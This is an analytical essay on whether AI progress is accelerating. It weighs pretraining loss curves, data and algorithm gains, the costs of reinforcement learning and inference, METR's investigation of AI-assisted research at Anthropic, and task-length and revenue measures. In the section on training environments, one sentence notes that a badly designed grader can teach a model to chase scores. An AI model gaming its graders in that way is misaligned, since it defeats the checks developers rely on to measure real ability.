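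Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that Sonnet had learned from a larger unreleased model. He put Sonnet's training cost at "a few $10M's", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. If SemiAnalysis was right that Sonnet did learn from a larger model, the cost of its improvement should include part of the cost of that model, and outsiders would have been wrong to infer that Anthropic had stopped building large models just because it hadn't released a new one.

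### How much improvement remains at a fixed loss

Kaplan's comparison covers only a few models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a November 2026 post, Vladimir Ivanov estimated the size of the effect across 19 open-weight reasoning models. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so Ivanov could measure every model's loss himself on the same text.

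He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the loss of its underlying pretrained model. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. For two models with the same loss, it predicts that the one released a year later will score 6.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Scores at a fixed loss therefore rose 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier (interval 35% to 75%).

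The result changed little when Ivanov measured loss on web text, computer code or a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. This answers the criticism that OpenAI's loss figures, which come only from code, might exaggerate progress if developers have recently trained more on code. The estimate changed more when he used only one company's models, but it stayed within the margins of error.

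Ivanov doubts how well the figure transfers to closed models such as Claude and GPT. Developers of open models can train on answers from stronger closed models, but a company at the frontier has no stronger model to train on. The release date is also a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months, including larger budgets for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. His estimate is therefore evidence that about half of the improvement came without a lower loss, but it may still have cost a great deal.

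A fixed loss is also a stricter condition than a fixed pretraining budget, because better data and algorithms let a developer reach a lower loss each year for the same money. A developer with a flat pretraining budget should therefore improve faster than Ivanov's fixed-loss rate if the rest of its spending keeps growing.

### Better data and better recipes

Data and algorithms determine how much a model learns from each unit of pretraining compute. Developers improve data by collecting more text, removing duplicates and junk, and selecting the passages models learn most from. They improve algorithms by finding better network designs, training settings and methods for adjusting the network's parameters.

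Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the contributions of model-building recipes and training data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models pairing old and new recipes with old and new data. Losses can't be compared fairly across models trained on different data, so they compared performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

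In runs of up to 10^19 calculations, the newer data improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and the newer recipes as much as using 3.7 times. The two improvements hardly depended on each other, and a simple sum of their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year.

The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on scrapes of the whole internet and uses a trained classifier to select text that should improve a model. The gain probably came more from quality than quantity at this scale, because a training run of 10^19 calculations needs only about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText held. That figure assumes about six calculations per parameter for each token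 and the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

The largest commercial runs use about ten million times as much compute, and Patel and Han give reasons to expect a different balance there. Poor text wastes much of a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can absorb mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which gives worse results than a single pass through a larger, rougher collection. Many recipe improvements matter because they keep large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that experiments with small models can't measure.

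Data also has a limit, since there is only one internet and curators can improve a fixed body of text only so far. Patel and Han write that if artificially generated text adds little, the main source of pretraining progress will stall. They did not test such text and say they have no active reason to expect a stall. Their experiment supports the view that better data can substitute for more compute, but it can't show how long that will remain true.

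### What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning cost

Reinforcement learning and inference compute explain most of the gaps in Kaplan's table, so it matters whether they have diminishing returns too. Ord argues in the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* that they do, and that the returns to reinforcement learning are especially poor.

His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the second slope is half as steep, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. In a later chart combining o1 and o3,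 accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which fits this estimate.

The early gains still took little extra compute, because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only about 9%, from 1.01 to 1.10 times the amount used for pretraining. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold, from 2 units to 11. The one after that raises it about ninefold, from 11 to 101. A chart from the developer xAI suggested that it had reached equal compute for the two stages with its model Grok 4 in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind.

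He concluded that developers may have "lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". This has not held up as a general forecast, since pretraining loss began to fall quickly again within months, but his arithmetic about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on it. If an input starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds little to the training bill, but increasing it tenfold again nearly doubles the bill.

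At this stage, developers also spend money on training environments and expert-written material, as well as chips. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments in which models practise tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. It also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who says developers spend billions of dollars on doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of such environments, and a badly designed grader in any of them can teach a model to chase scores. If every new skill needs its own environment and experts, these costs will grow with the range of work developers want their models to do.

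More inference lets a model try several approaches, check its work and start again. Ord estimates that most of the improvement from the first reasoning models came from chains of thought about 30 times longer. The developer pays for longer answers each time someone asks for one, whereas training happens once and its cost can be spread over every customer.

Whether more reinforcement learning or longer thinking is cheaper depends on how much a model will be used. In Ord's data, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it think three times as long. If reinforcement learning already costs as much as pretraining, the tenfold increase costs as much as nine more pretraining runs. Thinking three times as long adds twice the existing inference bill. Reinforcement learning is then cheaper if the model's lifetime inference bill would exceed about four and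 a half times its pretraining cost. A company with many customers might reasonably pay for the extra training when a small competitor with the same technology could not.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes two parts of Ord's argument. The evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is weak, because the slopes behind it come from a few data points on charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. In one experiment, which used far less compute than o1, an improved reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it was a tiny part of the budget, so o1 may be a poor guide to what a careful developer can achieve.

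Epoch AI also argues that the inference burden is temporary. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token from the newer model cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

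The fall in price is strong evidence against the worry that good AI will stay expensive to use. It helps less with a developer's financing problem, because the next level of capability may again cost $50,000 per task at first. Epoch AI also concedes that the measured fall may overstate the real one, since small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

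*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a February 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a model that uses more compute isn't necessarily less efficient, because it may be taking on bigger tasks. A person who works on a project for a week also costs more than one who works for an hour, without being less efficient. The useful measure is therefore the model's cost as a fraction of what a human would charge for the same task. If tasks become three times longer and three times more expensive to complete, that fraction stays the same and the model is just as competitive.

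For each model, Redwood Research expects cost to rise in proportion to task length up to some point, after which extra compute helps less and less. Better models extend this proportional range to longer tasks. This kind of improvement can continue without bringing the cost of AI closer to that of human labour, whereas developers can only improve results so many times by spending a larger fraction of the human cost. Redwood suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came from extending the proportional range, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

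The distinction is sound, but the charts behind it contain invented data, and the conclusion about 2025 is only a suspicion. A reader's comment under the post proposes testing that conclusion by checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do. If they do, frontier models are becoming less competitive with people at the tasks the models have just learned to do.

These criticisms weaken Ord's case, but it is still relevant to premise 1. Developers gained a lot from a small amount of reinforcement learning, and they can't repeat the cheap part of that increase. How much the next part will cost depends on methods that have changed since o1, and companies publish too little about them for outsiders to calculate it.

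### Methods that pay only at large scale

Better algorithms can help offset rising costs by making every chip more productive, but some bring little benefit in small training runs and a large one in big runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each token. In his made-up example, the design has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a run of 10^20 calculations and by 4 in a run of 10^25.

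Scaling formulas show how this can happen. Suppose the reducible loss is A·C^(−a) with an old method and B·C^(−b) with a new one, where C is the compute used. If a and b are equal, the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If b is larger, the ratio of the compute the old method needs to the compute the new method needs for the same loss grows in proportion to C^(b/a − 1), where C is the new method's compute. If b is 25% larger than a, this ratio grows tenfold with every 10,000-fold increase in C.

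In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for such methods among past improvements. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group removed individual improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Without any one of most of these improvements, the model needed less than twice as much compute. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying their separate effects had predicted 21.7. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the group could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

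They then compared two kinds of network at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The older kind, the LSTM, processes text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The Transformer, which replaced it after 2017, relates all the tokens in a passage directly to one another. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage grew with scale.

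Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2023 levels of compute and found that the change from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on balancing model size and data gave a further factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements together gave 2.6. Multiplied together, these make a total gain of about 3,360. The first two gains grow with scale, and they account for 88% of the total when measured logarithmically.

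The estimate extrapolates from very small models to runs many thousands of times larger, so a modest error in the LSTM's exponent would change it a lot. Ho and colleagues' figure is also 6.5 times as large. Better data may explain part of the difference, but the researchers did not test this. Based on other studies, they judged that better data contributed at most a factor of three, far below Patel and Han's twelvefold, though they call their own estimate highly uncertain. The direct comparison of the two networks is firmer evidence than the total, and it is enough to establish that a major improvement can depend on scale.

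If that pattern is common, money affects algorithmic progress as well as the size of training runs. A developer with little compute gets less from the same published idea than one with more. It may also fail to recognise a good idea, because a method that will matter at large scale can look unremarkable, or harmful, in a small experiment. Slower growth in compute could then slow algorithmic progress too.

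Anthropic's experience seems to contradict this, since most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. Kaplan attributes their strength largely to better algorithms and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in one run. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning all need a great deal of it. An efficient final run may therefore depend on a very large research budget, and new ideas can make a particular model cheaper to train even as they become more expensive to find.

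### AI help with the research

AI systems may make ideas easier to find. In September 2026, Boston 25 News reported figures that Anthropic had published about its own research, in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development, up from none in February. Leading a task meant completing most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision. Researchers did about 90% of all the work in collaboration with Claude, and about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering.

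These figures show who does the work, and research may not advance in the same proportion. The agents also use inference compute, so the company replaces some of its spending on salaries with spending on chips. The benefit is probably greatest where ideas are quick to test. Patel and Han cite researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that much of the past progress in data was of this kind, since an automated researcher could try different selections of text, train a model on each and compare the results.

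Whether such help can offset diminishing returns depends on how much algorithms improve for each increase in research effort. Davidson describes a common way of estimating this:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In the models he discusses, AI does the research and the number of chips is fixed. If r is greater than 1, each improvement in algorithms makes the AI researchers productive enough to find the next one sooner, and progress accelerates. If r is less than 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the researchers' productivity, and progress slows.

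Methods that work better at larger scale can make r look too high. In the past, companies increased their compute after discovering a method, which raised the method's measured benefit. With a fixed stock of chips, that part of the benefit would not appear. In Davidson's made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 calculations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 calculations, which suggests an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold. But if the company had used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 calculations, the 2025 methods could have matched the result with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5-fold.

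Davidson thinks the bias is small in practice, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and compute grows little in that time. In his example, with a full year between the models, the correction lowers r by about a quarter. If r were only slightly above 1, a correction that large would bring it below 1. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether r is that close to 1, and Davidson asks the companies to publish the measurements needed to find out.

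## What the measurements show about the pace of improvement

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed far more about the pace of their own progress than they had before. Their figures and public benchmarks can be used to test premise 2, that models keep improving as long as the inputs keep growing. Models have kept improving so far. Several measures also suggest that they are improving faster than they were two or three years ago, but estimates of the speedup range from almost none to sevenfold. The estimates differ partly because the measures cover different abilities and partly because small choices in the analysis change the results.

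### Pretraining loss

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The sevenfold figure depends on where the two lines meet, a problem that a rougher calculation avoids. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of 0.91, and by November 2026 OpenAI had a model with a loss of about 0.76. The loss therefore fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, which is nearly twice the early rate and about a quarter of the later one.

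Under the scaling formula, if effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. The fall became steeper instead, which under the formula means that effective compute began to grow faster. The table shows how much effective compute would have had to grow in a year to produce each rate, starting from a loss of 0.90 and using the exponent of 0.155 from Gundlach and colleagues' formula.

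| Assumed irreducible loss | Growth needed for a fall of 0.022 | Growth needed for a fall of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 24-fold |
| 0.65 | 1.8-fold | 550-fold |

Fogelson and colleagues assume that a frontier developer's effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. The early rate is far below that under every assumption in the table, and it is less than twofold with the older exponent of 0.05 and no floor. The later rate could be lower or much higher than 11-fold, depending on the floor. The slow years therefore need explaining at least as much as the fast one.

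The pseudonymous LessWrong writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up all at once. The bend in the curve coincides with a model from about March 2026, known inside the company as Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. On gw's account, OpenAI first fixed its problems with pretraining, then applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing power that had built up in the meantime. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time to scale up at least once more, especially if the runs overlapped.

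gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises Cotra and Denain for leaving it out. It is close to OpenAI's own explanation, which credits long-term research and investment in compute more than automation. But OpenAI adds that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models, so the share due to automation may be growing.

If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI uses up its backlog of delayed research and spare computing power. If AI-assisted research is becoming the main cause, the steep fall could continue. Pachocki expects new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to the middle of that range in a little over five months at the 2026 rate, or in about three years at the earlier rate.

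The bend might also come partly from how OpenAI took the measurements. thezvi reports that Toby Ord has this concern. thezvi doubts that Ord is right but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Another known complication is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, while GPT-4o used a newer one. Loss is an average per token, so if the newer tokeniser puts more text into each token, there is more to predict per token and the loss goes up, even though the model predicts the text just as well.

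If the newer tokeniser divided the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 on the older scale, and OpenAI's graph would leave out the equivalent of two years of progress at the early rate. This could make progress before 2026 look slower than it was, but it couldn't explain the steep fall in 2026, because the tokeniser changed about two years earlier.

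The choice of model size could have a similar effect. If a developer makes a series of small models and then larger ones, measured progress can appear to speed up even if the pace of research has not changed. According to thezvi, GPT-4.5 has about the same loss as the much newer GPT-5.5, so OpenAI had already reached that level in early 2025 with an unusually large model.

Low scores are not limited to OpenAI's models, which makes a pure artefact unlikely. thezvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, as reporting a loss of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, using the same tokeniser. That is close to the result for the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman also suggested measuring loss per byte of text, which would remove the problem with tokenisers.

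Anthropic's loss has fallen too, as the curve Kaplan published shows. It fell by 15% between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% between o3, released in April 2025, and the model with a loss of 0.76. The close match may be partly luck, since the companies use different test data with different floors. But an error confined to OpenAI's test set would hardly have produced a similar fall at Anthropic.

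### Capability indices

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster in 2024, while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

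In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI examined the change more closely. It used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index built from several benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning programs. For the mathematics index, the researchers assumed that a model answers a question correctly with probability

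P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each additional unit of θ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. The index can therefore keep rising at a steady rate after scores on easier questions approach 100%.

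The researchers then fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a particular date. They fitted each curve to the early results only and checked how well it predicted scores over the following six months, then added one more result and repeated the test. Judging the curves on new data guards against choosing a complicated curve merely because it passes through every point it was fitted to.

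On three of the four measures, progress clearly sped up rather than following a straight line. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI did not settle on a precise growth rate.

The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line predicted scores best, which means that models improved at a steady pace. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused recent reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

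The exception matters because the other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which have easily checked answers and which developers have deliberately worked on. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The measures also aren't independent. People write new benchmarks when models have mastered the old ones, and developers train models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. A shared bias could therefore change the slope of several measures at about the same time.

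Epoch AI published this analysis in April 2026, so most of the fall in OpenAI's loss came too late to affect it. The analysis is evidence about the effect of reasoning models but can't confirm the later acceleration.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about 2026 comes from one company. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal records and interviewing its staff. The records covered pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR did not try out those models itself.

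METR estimated that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports the same result as Anthropic's models gaining as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic's progress has hardly sped up.

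Anthropic's models improved relatively slowly before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster. Some of the increase may also have come from catching up with competitors, so it is risky to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole field.

METR's staff combined the index with evidence they could not publish. Most of those on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

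#### A jump or a steeper slope

Much of the apparent acceleration could have come from a single model. Early in 2026 Anthropic produced Claude Mythos Preview, the first in a family of models larger than Opus. Anthropic's own trend line through Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 index points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress. Opus 4.7 came out later but scored only 1.0 point above the line. Anthropic might therefore have made one large jump without changing its underlying pace.

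Before METR published its results, this was a reasonable reading of the public models, as thezvi acknowledges, but the unreleased models are evidence against it. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026, and their scores continued the steeper trend. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9.

There could also have been both a jump and a faster trend. In another LessWrong post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) fitted METR's data with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line. The later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice that rate only recently, but says the pattern could be noise because the error bars on individual scores are very wide.

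Whether a developer's progress jumped or sped up matters for predicting its next model, because a jump raises the level only once, while a steeper slope adds to the gain every year. With the rounded figures above, a developer that jumps 5.8 points and then improves at the old rate of 13.6 points a year gains 33 points in two years. A developer that improves 1.9 times as fast without a jump gains about 52.

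#### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that Anthropic did not get these results by increasing its training compute faster than before, which makes the finding important for premise 1. METR had expected diminishing returns to make a clear acceleration difficult, because it would have required remarkable growth in Anthropic's other inputs. The investigators found no sign of a shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. They were not confident, since their view of several possible bottlenecks changed as they received more detailed information.

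They attributed most of the increase to AI systems that help with research. According to Brinsa, METR's subjective estimate of AI's share was about 80% by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double the figure staff gave for another model a few months earlier.

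METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if individuals work twelve times faster, overall progress may speed up by much less. If half of a project is writing code and that half becomes 12 times faster, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times faster. The other half might be spent waiting for a training run, which a better coding assistant doesn't shorten. AI can still change which experiments people attempt. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip ideas that would take a day or two to implement and now try far more of them.

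The acceleration may have other explanations. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring as a major factor, and one of the two thought it was the most important. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. This does not contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in staff or research spending.

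AI-assisted research also costs money. dprkay cites an OpenAI chart on which AI use by a researcher at the company's 90th percentile reached about $7,500 a day in August 2026, double the figure five weeks earlier. If that is the price customers pay and the true cost is a tenth of it, as dprkay supposes, the cost is roughly $190,000 per such researcher in a working year. A few more doublings would make it a serious expense even for a large laboratory. Faster progress may therefore need more money even if training compute grows at the same rate.

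Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

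Anthropic's own estimate had been slightly more cautious. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low. METR used figures from that version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Anthropic and METR therefore disagreed mainly about how to describe the number.

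### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon expresses progress in units that are easier to interpret than index points. Lee gives a series of estimates for leading models at a 50% success rate:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, every four months or slightly less between o1 and GPT-5, and every three months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. The last figure is uncertain because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At 5 hours, the doubling time after GPT-5 would be about eight months, which would mean progress slowed down, while at 66 hours it would be about six weeks.

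METR could narrow the interval by adding harder tasks, but each needs a reliable estimate of how long it would take a person, and tasks that take days or weeks are expensive to time.

Lee also points out that benchmark tasks, even long ones, are well defined and self-contained, and that a program can usually check the result. At work, people often have to figure out what the task is, deal with colleagues and change their goals, and they may disagree about whether the job was done well. Models could improve quickly on METR's tasks and much more slowly on this kind of work.

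### Realistic work

Naam argues that this has already happened, citing internal data from the companies. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly figures for January to July on how often its models succeeded at tasks of different lengths that its researchers had given them. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model, and OpenAI extended its series in November.

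Naam estimates that the length of these tasks at an 80% success rate is about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure above the published one to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools the models used. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached four hours at the same success rate. Estimates based on later index scores are 33 times higher than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times higher than Google's.

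Part of the gap arises because METR's task lengths are based on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Even when divided by ten, the benchmark estimates are three to four times too high for OpenAI and Google.

The pace of improvement depends more on how fast the horizon grows than on its current level. Models that double their horizon every four months would close even a hundredfold gap, about seven doublings, in a little over two years. On METR's benchmark, a rise of about five index points has usually accompanied a doubling of the 80% horizon. dprkay gives the recent slope of Anthropic's index as about 29 points a year, which would double the horizon every two months. But Naam finds that between June and October 2026 OpenAI's internal horizon grew nowhere near that fast, and much more slowly than the benchmarks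 implied.

Naam's comparison also has weaknesses. The series for realistic work is short and comes mostly from one company. Researchers also choose which tasks to give a model. As models improve, they may hand over vaguer and harder work of the same length, so the success rate could stay flat while the models' abilities rise. METR's fixed set of tasks does not have this problem. The fast-rising index belongs to Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures for its own researchers' work. Naam has made a good case that benchmarks overstate what models can do in ordinary research, but his evidence that they also overstate the rate of improvement is weaker.

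#### An open-ended research task

In July 2026, METR tried to measure realistic research more directly, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes in about two years, over 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two leading contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the work behind each step. Both methods produced estimates of about 16 hours of human work for every 1% increase in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

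Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 per run. For each model, METR calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which human and AI work give the same improvement. AI work is cheaper only below that budget. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 produced real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300.

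The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle be used, although many were not very original. The models' contributions were small, and METR calls its estimate of human costs very uncertain. But the newer models succeeded where the older ones had failed completely, so models have improved on at least one open-ended task. Only two models scored above zero, too few to measure how fast performance on the task is improving. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

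The same test illustrates diminishing returns on a small scale. The volunteers had already found the large savings, so the AI models started from a program that was hard to improve. According to the contributors, most of the human work had gone into ideas that failed. A model that can try many ideas with little effort might eventually have an advantage here, but none of the six did this well enough to beat people at larger budgets.

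#### Workers who won't give up their tools

To measure AI's effect on ordinary work, METR ran a controlled experiment with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025. It found that AI tools made them about 20% slower. METR began a larger experiment that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the new results were unreliable.

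METR's experiment required programmers to do some of their tasks without AI, and a growing number refused to take part on those terms. Those who benefited most from the tools were probably the least willing to give them up, so the experiment would tend to underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

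The refusals suggest that programmers valued the tools much more than they had a year earlier. They don't measure how fast the tools improved, because people may be as unwilling to work without a tool that saves them 10% of their time as without one that saves them half. The experiment became less informative as the tools became more popular, much as METR's time horizons became less precise as models mastered the tasks.

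#### Revenue as a measure of pace

Revenue avoids some of these problems, since customers pay for whatever they find useful. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate.

Combined revenue growth can accelerate like this without any company growing faster. Todd points out that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up a larger share of the total each year.

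An index of the best available model can steepen for a similar reason. If a developer that improves quickly overtakes one that improves slowly, the index rises faster from then on, even though neither developer has sped up. Distinguishing this from a true acceleration requires figures for individual companies. METR had such figures for Anthropic, which is one reason its investigation is valuable despite the redactions.

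### Where the measures agree

The measures that showed an acceleration do not place it at the same time.

| Measure | When the pace changed | Later rate compared with earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best model | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| METR time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times |
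| WeirdML V2 index | No change found | About the same |

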